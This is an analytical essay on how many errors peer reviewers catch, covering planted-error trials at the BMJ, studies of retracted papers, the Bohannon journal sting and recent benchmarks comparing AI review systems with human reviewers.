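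More importantly, these are the shares of omissions that authors repaired, which can differ from the shares that reviewers noticed. Authors added registration details to 22 manuscripts, but reviewers had mentioned registration in only 11, so much of the prompting must have come from elsewhere, perhaps the editors. Hopewell and colleagues also found 16 cases in which reviewers made a useful comment and the authors changed nothing. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* found that asking reviewers to check particular items did not make the published articles noticeably more complete, but the reviewers may have commented more and the authors may have ignored them.

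Reviewers also made some papers worse. In 15 of the 93 manuscripts, they asked for analyses that were not in the trial's plan, and the authors added them without saying so. Planted-error experiments end when the review arrives, so they cannot measure errors that reviewing introduces.

### Papers that journals later retracted

Missing details are mostly less serious than the major errors planted in the journal experiments, but the problems that lead to retraction are at least as serious. Zheng's team studied 160 retracted papers and obtained 260 first-round reviews of them from Publons, a website where reviewers can record their work. Two people compared each review with the reasons for the retraction, and a third settled their disagreements.

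Of the 260 reviews, 68 (26%) raised at least one of the problems that later led to the retraction. (The paper's conclusion gives 24.6%, which does not match these counts.) Reviewers raised problems with results in about 36% of the reviews where they could have, with data in 34%, with methods or analysis in 31%, and with plagiarism in 11%. The figure for data is surprisingly close to the one for methods, since reviewers could not see much of the data, but some data problems are visible. One reviewer wrote that "some bands in different blots look very similar", and the journal later retracted the paper for image manipulation.

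Only 21 of the reviews (8%) recommended rejection, while 128 (49%) recommended acceptance or minor revision. About a tenth praised the aspect of the paper that later led to its retraction. By contrast, about two thirds of the reviewers of the first paper in the BMJ trial recommended rejecting it. Part of this difference is inevitable, because journals do not usually publish papers that reviewers tell them to reject. But it may also be partly because papers with nine major errors look much worse than the flawed papers reviewers usually see.

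The 26% could be too high for two reasons. Retraction notices are often vague, and when one mentioned only "unreliable results", the team counted as a match any comment that results might be unreliable. A retraction also happens only after somebody finds the problem, so the best-hidden errors are not on the list.

A detection rate estimated from real errors in published papers could be too low, because the sample leaves out manuscripts that journals rejected. Suppose that 100 manuscripts each contain one serious error and reviewers catch 30 of them. If editors reject 20 of those 30 and publish everything else, 80 papers appear, and reviewers caught the error in only 10. Anyone studying the published papers would find a detection rate of 12.5%, even though the true rate was 30%.

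This bias could be large for the problems that lead to retraction. If journals published manuscripts with a detected problem roughly a tenth as often as the others, reviewers could have caught 80% of the problems and Zheng and colleagues would still have found that they caught only about 26%. That assumption is strong but not absurd when the problem is faked data. The studies of missing details also used only published trials, but there the bias is probably much smaller, since an editor has little reason to reject a trial over a missing sentence that the authors can add.

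Zheng's team also found that reviewers were more likely to raise the problem that eventually emerged when their other reviews dealt with similar topics. The odds roughly doubled with each ten-point rise in the team's measure of similarity, although the confidence interval was wide (1.2 to 4.0). If this reflects expertise, using non-specialists may have lowered detection rates in planted-error experiments.

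### Comparing the rates

| Source | Errors | Who identified them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | Nine major errors in each of three papers | The experimenters | An average reviewer without training mentioned 24% to 30% |
| Emerson and colleagues | Five subtle errors | The experimenters | An average reviewer mentioned 8% or 17%, depending on the trial's results |
| *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* | 421 inadequate items in 119 manuscripts | Pairs of experienced assessors | All the reviewers of a manuscript together criticised 19% |
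| Hopewell and colleagues | 203 missing details of trial design | Pairs of researchers using a checklist | Authors added 20% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Problems that led to retraction | Retraction notices | 26% of reviews raised at least one |

Studies without an independent list of errors can make peer review look far more effective. *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports* examined reports to an American research funder for spin, which means presenting results as better than they are. Reviewers or editors identified at least some spin in 55 of 64 reports (86%), but this figure does not show how much they missed. Arthur, in *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, rated how well the review process had handled errors in 12 articles and gave a median score of 4.5 out of 5, but one person's impression of the reviews cannot show which errors nobody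 mentioned.

The studies that had a list of the errors in real manuscripts suggest that reviewers miss most of those too. This counts against the objection that the low rates arise only because the experiments are artificial. The evidence is strongest for missing details, where the selection of published papers matters least, and weaker for serious errors.

The agreement is much less useful as a check on any particular figure. The planted-error rates in the table range from 8% to 30%, so almost any low rate for natural errors would match one of them. The results also measure different things. The 19% in the study of early-career reviewers is similar to the BMJ's rates, but it is for a whole group of reviewers, and the share for a single reviewer is not similar.

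Reviewers could catch planted and natural errors at the same rate even if the planted ones were unrepresentative, because differences in the errors' difficulty and the reviewers' expertise could cancel out. For example, specialists might catch 30% of the natural errors in papers from their own field, while people from other fields catch 30% of some easier planted ones. If specialists reviewed the planted paper, they would catch more than 30% of its planted errors.

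A better test would compare real and invented errors under the same conditions. Researchers could take serious errors from published corrections and retraction notices, put one into each of many sound manuscripts, and put an invented error into other copies of the same manuscripts. Editors would then send each copy to the kind of reviewer they normally choose. If reviewers caught both kinds of error equally often, the planted-error rates would be much easier to apply to ordinary submissions, at least for errors that someone has found.

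## From one reviewer's misses to an editor's decision

Editors rarely decide based on a single report, so one reviewer's detection rate doesn't show how often bad papers are published. Some writers have still used it to draw conclusions about peer review as a whole, Richard Smith most forcefully.

### Smith's argument

In his 1997 editorial, Smith wrote that Godlee's experiment "might also be interpreted" as showing that peer review does not work. His view hardened later. In 2006, Smith called peer review poor at detecting gross defects, but thought the important question was how to improve it. By 2015, in Times Higher Education, Smith was calling it ineffective and proposing that researchers publish everything online and let the world decide what matters. (His figures had drifted too. He now wrote of 300 reviewers, a fifth of whom found nothing, where the editorial had 221 replies and 16%.)

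The argument is roughly that a single reviewer misses most of the major errors in a paper and journals publish the errors that reviewers miss, so peer review does little to keep bad research out of journals.

There is good evidence that individual reviewers miss most major errors, at least of the kind experimenters plant. It is much less certain that journals then publish the errors a reviewer misses. The planted-error experiments could not test this because they ended when the reviews came in.

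Smith's separate evidence that bad research gets published includes a report that more than 85% of preclinical studies could not be replicated. But a finding can fail to replicate because of chance, or because of faults in data that no reviewer saw. The figure also doesn't show what journals would contain without peer review. As Smith pointed out in 1997, nobody had run the equivalent of a placebo-controlled trial, comparing peer review with editors who publish what they like and leave criticism to the correspondence columns. Without that comparison, it is hard for either critics or defenders of peer review to say how much it achieves.

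### What several reviewers catch together

An error gets past a group of reviewers only if every one of them misses it. Suppose each reviewer has the same chance *p* of mentioning an error, and that they work independently. The chance that all *k* of them miss it is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the pooled detection rate, the share of errors that at least one of them mentions, is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Reviewers of the first paper in the BMJ training trial mentioned 2.58 of nine major errors on average, so *p* is 0.287. On this calculation, three such reviewers would together catch 64% of the errors (1 − 0.713³), or 5.7 of the nine.

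That estimate is too high because it assumes all nine errors are equally hard to find. Suppose reviewers catch three of the errors 60% of the time and the other six only 13% of the time. A single reviewer still catches 2.58 errors on average. But three reviewers together catch about 2.8 of the three easy errors and 2.0 of the six hard ones, a total of 4.9, or 54%. Many of the errors the extra reviewers catch are easy ones that another reviewer has already found.

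| Reviewers | Errors caught if all nine are equally hard | Errors caught if three are easy and six are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 (29%) | 2.6 (29%) |
| 2 | 4.4 (49%) | 4.0 (44%) |
| 3 | 5.7 (64%) | 4.9 (54%) |
| 5 | 7.3 (82%) | 6.0 (66%) |

The 60% and 13% are invented, but the errors in that trial certainly differed in difficulty. Roughly 55% of reviewers mentioned the biased randomisation, while an average of 25% mentioned each of the other eight errors. If those eight were all equally hard to catch, three reviewers would together catch 61% of the nine. They presumably weren't, so the true figure is probably lower, perhaps between 50% and 60%. Two reviewers, the usual number, would catch a bit under half.

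Differences in skill between reviewers don't change these averages if the editor picks reviewers at random, because the chance of catching each error already averages over strong and weak reviewers. They do make the outcome for a particular paper less predictable. But editors don't pick at random. Three clinicians from the same specialty may all miss the same statistical error, so the formula would overstate what they catch together. A clinician, a statistician and someone who knows the earlier literature could catch more errors than it predicts.

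The pooled rate counts an error as caught if one reviewer mentions it, even if the other two praised the methods. Pooling reviews gives the editor more correct criticisms but also more mistaken ones, and the editor has to tell them apart. The same problem arises when several AI systems read the same paper.

### One fatal flaw is enough

Reviewers can keep a bad paper out of a journal without finding everything wrong with it. If an editor rejects a trial because treatment was decided by a coin flip at midnight, the journal also avoids publishing the errors nobody noticed. Greenhalgh listed three fatal flaws for the BMJ, a detection rate of 38% at best, but she also told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, which was enough for them to reject it.

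Reviewers' recommendations are therefore worth examining along with the errors they found. Boudreau examines them for Baxt's migraine paper. Only 15 (7.5%) of the 199 reviewers who made a recommendation wanted to accept it. If an editor drew three of them at random, at least two would favour acceptance about 1.6% of the time. Boudreau gives "less than 1.5 percent" because he starts from a rounded 7%. He expects the real risk to be lower still, since an editor would read the paper too and would choose reviewers who knew the subject.

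This is a fair reason not to conclude from a 32% detection rate that two thirds of bad papers get published. But counting only outright acceptances makes peer review look better than it is. Another 67 reviewers asked for a revision, and papers are often published after revision. If requests for revision count as favourable, 41% of the reviewers were favourable, and at least two out of three reviewers would be favourable about 37% of the time. Some of those papers would fail at a later round, but others might come back with tidier tables and the same errors.

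How much this matters depends on the editor. In *In defence of peer review*, a reply to a later article by Smith, the Oxford psychologist Dorothy Bishop (2011) objected to treating reviews as votes and argued that reviewers should advise and editors should decide. She complained, though, that many editors just go back to the reviewers until they agree. With the same reviewers catching the same errors, an editor who turned down the migraine paper whenever any of three reviewers advised rejection would let it through only 7% of the time, while one who followed the majority would let it through to revision 37% of the time.

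Emerson's antibiotic trial is much worse for this defence of peer review. Its five errors were subtle, and 97.3% of reviewers recommended publishing the version with a positive result, so that version would be published under any voting rule. Even for the version that found no difference, which 80% of reviewers favoured, a majority of a three-person panel would be favourable about 90% of the time. Perhaps five subtle errors don't justify rejecting a paper, though the midnight coin flip plainly does. Still, it would be a mistake to generalise from the migraine paper to flawed papers that look sound.

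### Where rejected papers go

Smith's side has a good reply, because authors can send a rejected paper to another journal. If enough journals consider it, one is likely to accept it eventually, so rejection may only delay publication.

Many rejected papers appear elsewhere. Kyle Siler and his colleagues followed 1,008 submissions to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and the *Lancet*. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014), the three journals rejected 946 of them, 722 without outside review, and other journals later published 757 of the 946 (80%). The share was lower at *Clinical Otolaryngology*, a specialist journal, where 511 of 917 rejected manuscripts (56%) eventually came out elsewhere, after more than a year on average, according to Discover's *What happens to rejected papers*.

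By contrast, an older study, *Peer review is an effective screening process to evaluate medical manuscripts*, traced 125 papers by North American authors that the *American Journal of Surgery* rejected in 1989. It found that 62% did not appear in another core medical journal during the study period. The three results are less contradictory than they look, because papers sent to the *Lancet* are probably better to begin with than those sent to a specialist journal, and authors in 1989 had fewer places to try.

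None of these studies shows how often a *seriously flawed* paper eventually gets published. Journals reject most papers for reasons that include lack of novelty or poor fit, and a sound but unexciting paper can reasonably be published elsewhere. Authors may also have corrected their mistakes between rejection and publication.

John Bohannon, a journalist, tested this more directly for *Science* in 2013. Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) describes how he wrote a dull but believable paper claiming that a molecule from a lichen inhibits the growth of cancer cells. Its elementary flaws included missing controls and implausible claims about how the effect changed with the dose. A computer program swapped in different molecules, lichens and cancer cells to make hundreds of versions with the same scientific content. Bohannon submitted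 these to 304 open-access journals, using invented author names.

| Outcome | Journals |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 157 |
| Rejected | 98 |
| Apparently abandoned by their owners | 29 |
| Still reviewing when *Science* went to press | 20 |

Of the 255 journals that reached a decision, 62% accepted the paper. In a passage quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, Bohannon explained that when reviewers raised a serious scientific problem, he sent back a revision with more photographs of lichens, fancier formatting and more detail on the methods, but left the fatal flaws in place.

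Only 36 of the 304 journals sent comments identifying the flaws, according to infoDOCKET's *Scholarly Publishing* (2013), and 16 of those accepted the paper anyway. The other 141 of the 157 acceptances came from journals that sent no such comments. Many of these journals probably did little or no reviewing, in which case the sting is weak evidence of how well reviewers detect errors. The 16 acceptances from journals that did identify the flaws are in some ways worse for peer review, because someone had already found the flaws and better detection would not have helped.

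The sample also limits what the sting can show. Of Bohannon's targets, 121 came from a list of suspected "predatory" publishers, which take authors' fees and do little or no reviewing, 167 came from a general directory of open-access journals, and 16 were on both. He left out subscription journals because he thought they would take too long to reply, and he told Retraction Watch that he was making no claim about how open-access and subscription journals compare. Journals owned by the well-known publishers Elsevier, Sage and Wolters Kluwer also accepted the paper. *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal, rejected it and was the only journal to raise its ethical problems.

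Bohannon's result shows that in 2013 an author willing to pay could get a worthless paper published. So "peer reviewed" is a weak guarantee when the reader knows nothing about the journal. But readers can take account of where a paper appeared, so the result doesn't show that review at the BMJ is pointless. Lisa Wells, answering Smith's 2015 article, made a related point about physics and mathematics, where researchers post papers online before review. She wrote that good and bad work appear side by side there, and a reader has to know the subject to tell them apart.

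### A filter or a ranking

Boudreau concludes from these experiments and others that peer review is more reliable at filtering out bad papers than at ranking good ones. The evidence on ranking comes largely from grants. When a second set of reviewers reassessed proposals to the US National Science Foundation, their scores correlated with the first set's at about 0.60 to 0.66. The two sets disagreed mostly about proposals near the funding cutoff, and both recognised the clearly weak ones. In another study, where all the proposals were strong, individual reviewers hardly agreed.

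Siler's study is consistent with this, since some of the papers the three medical journals rejected were later cited more than any they accepted. Reviewers' rankings still have some value, however. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes work by Danielle Li and Leila Agha showing that, among funded grants, those with better review scores produced more publications and citations, though the relationship was very noisy.

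The case for the filter is weaker than the migraine figures suggest. Rejecting bad papers counts in its favor only if good ones fare better, and Baxt's team didn't test a version without the errors. Boudreau also relies on Cobey's resubmitted *Nature* article, which 94.5% of the journals that responded rejected. But some of them may have rejected it without noticing that it was a duplicate, as happened in an earlier experiment that Smith describes. Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 published papers from prestigious institutions, replaced the authors' names and affiliations with invented ones, and resubmitted them to the psychology journals that had printed them. Three journals noticed. The others rejected eight of the remaining nine papers on grounds of quality.

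The invented affiliations may have counted against those papers, and nine is a very small sample. Still, a process that rejects most submissions will reject most bad papers, whether or not anyone can recognise them as bad. Boudreau now words his conclusion more cautiously than he did in January 2026. In the current abstract, he calls it a "comparative hypothesis" and describes the evidence as consistent with it, which seems about right.

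The hypothesis is most plausible for papers with many serious faults, because reviewers have many chances to find a reason to reject them. A paper with a single major error gives reviewers only one chance. If 60% of reviewers would catch that error, all three reviewers of a paper will miss it about 6% of the time. If only 13% would catch it, all three will miss it 66% of the time, and the editor will have no reason to reject the paper unless he or she spots the error.

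## Using the journal figures as a human baseline for AI

An editor who wants more criticism of a manuscript can now ask an AI system instead of another reviewer, and writers who favour such systems often quote the journal experiments. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, which tested how three AI models judge the reporting of published trials, suggests that models could make up for some of the limits of peer review. It cites the finding that reviewers detect only three of nine planted errors, and adds that 16% of reviewers detected none. The 16% figure comes from Godlee's experiment, which used a paper with eight planted errors, so the passage may combine two experiments.

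*The role of large language models in the peer-review process* says that the OpenAI model GPT-4 performed comparably to human reviewers when it found 7 of 13 planted errors. Liu and Shah (2023) ran that test on 13 short computer science papers they had written with one error in each. Their summary of the test mentions no human readers, so the comparison was presumably with reviewers of other papers. With only 13 errors, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's detection rate runs from about 25% to 81%, which includes the BMJ's rate and a rate almost three times as high.

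A human baseline is a measured human result on a task, which researchers compare with an AI system's result on the same task. The journal experiments measured human results, but it is doubtful whether the AI systems have been doing the same task.

### What a fair baseline requires

If a model catches more errors than reviewers did, the comparison should leave its ability as the only plausible explanation. The model and the reviewers therefore need the same papers, planted errors, instructions and scoring rule, and similar limits on effort and review length.

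The journal experiments used medical papers, mostly reports of trials, while most recent AI tests have used papers from other fields. This matters because detection rates vary considerably even within one field. BMJ reviewers without training scored 24% on one trial report and 30% on another, and Emerson's reviewers caught twice as many errors in one version of a paper as in another that differed only in its results.

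Researchers could give a model the BMJ's own test papers, but these were altered versions of published trials, and the originals may be in the model's training data. A model that has memorised an original can spot the changes without judging the science. When Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested 12 AI reviewers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, they avoided this problem by planting errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers that had appeared after the models' training data ended.

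Experimenters also decide how hard their errors are to catch. Zubeldia and colleagues planted subtle, clear and blatant errors, ranging from a wrong sign on a minor term to percentages that add up to more than 100. Most systems caught more of the blatant ones. Each copy contained only four errors, compared with 14 in the BMJ's papers and 23 in Baxt's. Nobody has rated the errors from the journal experiments and the AI tests on a common scale of difficulty.

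The effect of instructions is large and easier to measure. The BMJ's standard guidance did not ask reviewers for a complete list of errors. Liu and Shah found that models did better when asked a specific question, such as where the errors were, than when asked to write a review. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older models on 145 planted errors. The models caught 12.1% when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check details, such as the numbers in the abstract against the tables.

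Zubeldia and colleagues found a bigger effect with Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that can open files and run programs. Given one sentence asking for a referee report, it caught 28.8% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. Given long, detailed instructions, with the same model and tools, it caught 61.0%. The first figure is almost exactly the BMJ reviewers' rate on their first paper, and the second is about twice that. Depending on the instructions, a writer could use the same system to argue that AI matches human reviewers or far outperforms them.

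Better instructions would probably help people too, though perhaps less than they help models. The scientists who read 100 trial reports specifically to find discrepancies each caught about 46% of the discrepancies. That is well above any average in the journal experiments, though a discrepancy within a report may be easier to find than a flaw in a trial's design.

Scoring also differs. Two researchers counted the errors each BMJ reviewer caught, while AI testers usually have another language model count them. Alharbi rechecked 63 of the scoring model's judgements and agreed with 92% of them, a respectable rate, but not every team checks as carefully.

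Researchers most often leave the conditions of effort and length unstated. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports of 101 benchmarks, or standard tests, for AI models that work with images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of the 49 stated a time limit for its human participants. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests in chemistry and biology, testers should report the number of people in a baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. The BMJ's researchers reported most of this information about their reviewers. Anyone who uses their figures as a baseline for AI has to report the differences between the two tests, and this information is usually missing.

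### GPT-5.5 and the BMJ's reviewers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems, counting some models twice because they ran with different settings. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, set to reason at length before answering, did best, catching 71 of the 100 errors. The average BMJ reviewer mentioned 29% of the major errors in the trial's first paper. GPT-5.5's rate is about two and a half times as high, but the two tests used different papers and errors, so the figures don't establish that it is that much better at finding errors.

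A gap of 42 percentage points is too large to be explained by chance. The 71% figure is based on 100 errors, so it is uncertain by about nine points either way, or somewhat more because the errors were in only ten papers. But the two tests also differed in almost every other way.

| | BMJ trial, first paper | Litvak's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | One report of a randomised trial | Ten psychology papers |
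| Planted errors | 9 major, 5 minor | 100 |
| Whose result | The average of 522 reviewers | The best of 11 systems |
| Who matched comments to errors | Two researchers | A language model, with spot checks |
| Comments per review | No count | About 51 |
| False alarms | No count | No count |
| Detection rate | 29% of major errors | 71% |

Comparing an average reviewer with the best of the 11 AI systems is biased towards AI. The median system caught 57 errors, and the worst, the commercial tool Reviewer3, caught 30, about the same share of errors as a BMJ reviewer.

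The 71 is hard to interpret because the models' scores depend partly on when Litvak stopped revising the errors. Litvak drew the errors from 62 categories, ranging from faulty statistics to conclusions that generalise too far. The first set was so easy for the models that the test could not separate them, so Litvak replaced it with harder errors, some made by deleting text. GPT-5.5 would presumably have scored close to 100 on the first set. Nobody made the BMJ's errors harder in response to reviewers' scores, so a fair test might show a gap wider than 42 points as easily as a narrower one.

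GPT-5.5's long reviews give it an advantage. It made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviews for *Nature* and its sister journals averaged 8.8 criticisms each. A reviewer who makes nine criticisms of a paper with ten planted errors cannot catch all ten unless one criticism covers two of them.

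Litvak's own results show how closely the score follows the number of comments.

| System | Comments per paper | Errors caught, of 100 | Errors caught per 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 51 | 71 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 70 | 66 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 59 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 23 | 52 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 42 | 21 |
| Reviewer3 | 13 | 30 | 24 |

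The ranking almost reverses in the last column. This does not prove that the longer reviews contained worse comments, because a system that has already caught most of the errors has fewer left to find. But GPT-5.5 might not be the best choice for a reader who has time for only a dozen comments.

If GPT-5.5 used one comment for each planted error it caught, about 440 of its other comments matched no planted error. Some of these were probably right, but Litvak did not check them and says the benchmark cannot measure false alarms.

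Other tests suggest that false alarms need not be overwhelming. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), people examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had reported in 60 published papers and confirmed 83% of them. The same checker caught 60% of 90 planted errors. But it reported only about five mistakes per paper, and a system that makes ten times as many comments may produce a higher share of false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms on clean copies of their papers. For most systems, fewer than 9% of the complaints in astrophysics were clearly false, but for the leading systems, 30% of the complaints in mathematics were.

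Long reviews also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly accepted one comment in 200 as a match for a given error, a system that makes nine comments would get undeserved credit for about 4% of the errors it missed, and one that makes 51 would get it for about 23%. Litvak told the judge to accept only precise matches, which should keep such mistakes rare, but checked only a few cases by hand.

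GPT-5.5 probably lists more planted errors than the average journal reviewer. In tests with other papers and other errors, the leading systems also found between 60% and 80%, while every group of reviewers in the BMJ trial averaged less than 40%, even after training. The size of the model's advantage is unknown, because differences in the errors, the instructions and the 51 comments may account for some of the 42-point gap.

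### What all the systems missed

Together, the 11 systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, which should be compared with what 11 reviewers would catch together. By the pooling formula, 11 BMJ reviewers would mention 98% of the major errors in the first paper if all were equally hard to find, and about 86% under the invented split into three easy errors and six hard ones. So this result gives no reason to think that a group of models catches more errors than an equally large group of people, although the models are far cheaper, with GPT-5.5 costing about 30 cents per paper.

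The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the statements about preregistration (recording a study's plan in advance) and the authors' assurance that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that gave the result they wanted.

An omission is hard to catch because the reader has to know what should be there. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would certainly have asked about unreported measures, but the benchmark included no human reviewers. In the study of 119 trial manuscripts, the usual reviewers criticised only 19% of the items that lacked required details. Litvak doesn't say how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so the seven could be most of the omissions or a small share of them.

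### Giving people and models the same errors

The obvious way to compare reviewers with AI systems is to give both the same manuscripts with planted errors. A study that does this with research papers is hard to find, though one may exist. Medical researchers have done it with shorter documents.

In *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Gertz and colleagues put common mistakes, such as confusing left and right, into 200 radiology reports. GPT-4 caught 82.7% of them. Senior radiologists caught 89.3%, and less senior radiologists and trainees caught 80.0%. GPT-4 was about average compared with people who read the same reports, so using the BMJ's 29% as the baseline would make its result look far more impressive than it was. Its clear advantage was speed, as it took 3.5 seconds per report while the fastest human reader took 25.

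*MEDEC* (2024) tested doctors and models on clinical notes, some with inserted errors, and found that the doctors did better. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), the best doctor scored 0.77 for correcting the errors and the best model 0.70. The models were from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation, so models may well have overtaken doctors since. Radiology reports and clinical notes are also much shorter than research papers, so a reader can give the whole text full attention.

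A fair comparison needs neutral scoring as well as the same documents. In *A new peer reviewer?*, Lettner, Ostojic and colleagues (2026) had two people and two models apply the same 13-question checklist to 13 published trials, and used the more experienced person's answers as the answer key. ChatGPT's answers differed from the key 18% of the time, and the less experienced person's differed 11% of the time. Where the key was wrong, a correct answer from ChatGPT counted as an error.

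A proper experiment with research papers would be feasible. If 20 reviewers read each of ten papers for two hours, the reviewing would take 400 hours, compared with the 469 hours that experts spent grading reviews for Kim and colleagues. The researchers would need new papers, because Litvak's are now public and future models may train on them. They could limit each human or AI reviewer to ten comments, include copies without planted errors, and have people score all the reviews without knowing who or what wrote them.

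They would also have to decide whether the reviewers may use AI. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,600 researchers in which over half had used AI tools while reviewing. One advantage of the journal figures is that reviewers in 1998 and 2004 had no language models to use.

### Experts compare criticisms of the same papers

Kim and colleagues met the first condition for a fair baseline, since their human reviewers and models reviewed the same papers. They chose 82 papers for which the journal had published the reviewers' reports and the authors had posted their original submission. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro then reviewed the original submissions. The models could open the supplementary files, read any code the authors had submitted and search the web, except for the publisher's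 sites, which hosted the published papers and their reviews.

The team split every review into individual criticisms. Forty-five scientists graded 2,960 of these, all on papers in their own specialties. They first judged whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated it as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A "fully positive" criticism was correct, had the top rating for significance and came with enough evidence.

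The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper were fully positive, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 3 to 20 percentage points.

| Reviewer | Correct | Fully positive | Fully positive criticisms per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% | 5.0 |
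| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% | 2.2 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published totals. GPT-5.2 had a higher share of good criticisms than the top-rated human, but the human made about twice as many good ones. A detection rate depends on how many problems a reviewer finds, so the number of good criticisms is a better basis for comparison with the BMJ's result than the share.

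The difference arises mainly because the team limited the models to five criticisms per paper but could not limit the human reviewers, who had already written their reviews. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap for the models. It held down the models' totals, but it may have raised their percentages, because a model told to make five points can leave out the trivial ones. Human reviewers mention typing errors and unclear figures because journals find that useful, but under this rating such comments count against them.

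Some evidence suggests that the limit did not inflate the models' scores much. The team later built PeerReview Bench, an automatic version of the test graded by an AI model. When they raised the limit for a newer model, GPT-5.4, from five criticisms to fifteen, the fully positive share went from 94% to 95%. But this result depends on the AI grader, which gave most models far higher marks than the scientists had given earlier models.

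GPT-5.2's lead came mostly from significance, the measure on which the scientists agreed least. Two scientists rating the same criticism chose the same one of three levels 60% of the time. They probably also knew which reviews came from models, because the questionnaire asked them which AI reviewers were as good as the humans. They judged GPT-5.2's review as a whole at least equal to the top-rated human's for 49% of the papers, which suggests rough equality more than a clear win. That is still impressive, since the top-rated human was the best of about three specialists a leading journal had chosen.

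None of this gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the 82 papers contained. Studies that grade whole reviews don't give one either. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco, Schroter and colleagues reported early results for five BMJ submissions. An editor gave the AI reviews an average of 4.1 out of 5 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, and the human reviews 2.7. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, graders who did not know the source of each review also scored the AI reviews of 40 cardiology manuscripts higher, at 13.2 points to 11.4.

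At the *Annals*, editors' grades were only a moderate guide to how well reviewers detected errors. They may be a worse guide for language models, which write orderly and constructive prose whether or not they have found the main problem.

### Different paragraphs

If people and models mostly find different problems, what each adds may matter more than which is better. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 2026) compared the official reviews of 70 papers from two AI conferences with the output of three AI review systems, and recorded which paragraphs each side criticised.

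On average, people and AI systems both criticised the same seven paragraphs of a paper. AI systems alone criticised another 15, and people alone another nine, so the overlap was 23% of all criticised paragraphs. People wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as complaints that it offered little new. The AI systems wrote more than their share of the comments on experiments, mathematics and specific claims.

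The 15 extra paragraphs that the AI systems criticised do not necessarily contain different errors. Some may have been sound, and Nguyen and colleagues had no list of the papers' errors to check against. The AI systems also received only the first ten pages of each paper, so the two sides did not read quite the same text. In one comment that the team quotes, an AI system complained that a proof was in an appendix "not included in the text". This may be a false alarm that the researchers caused by cutting the paper short.

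Kim and colleagues compared the content of the criticisms, not just their location, and found a similar result. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of the points in a human review, and a second human reviewer raised 26%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in any human review, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a planted-error test on papers from eight fields. The best system caught 71.6% of the errors, and six models working within the same system together caught 83.3%. Like Litvak, they tested no human reviewers on the planted errors, and the study's separate comparison with humans did not measure a detection rate.

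Newer models have since replaced all the models named in these studies, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 in the medical tests, the three models that Kim and colleagues' experts graded, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Current systems would probably do better on the whole, but a newer model does not always catch more errors. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 errors and the older Opus 4.6 caught 59, though a gap that small may be due to chance.

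### Better than reviewers, or good enough

Suppose a fair test showed that an AI system catches half of the major errors in papers like the BMJ's, where reviewers catch 29%. An editor choosing between the system and one more reviewer would have a good reason to choose the system. The result would be much less reassuring to a reader who wants to know whether a paper is sound. If the paper has three major errors and the system has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it will catch all three only one time in eight.

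A human baseline helps determine whether a system beats reviewers, but not whether it catches enough errors to be relied on. The 29% detection rate is what the experimenters found, and nobody set it as an acceptable level.

For the second question, the table gives the chance that a manuscript contains a major error even though the checker found nothing wrong. The chances are calculated assuming that one manuscript in five contains a single major error and that the checker never raises a false alarm.

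| Share of errors the checker catches | Chance of an error after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 0% (no check) | 20% |
| 29% | 15% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 71% | 7% |
| 93% | 2% |

A checker that catches half the errors catches far more than a BMJ reviewer does, but one in nine of the manuscripts it clears would still have a major error. That rate might be acceptable for choosing which papers to read first, but not for deciding which results doctors should act on.

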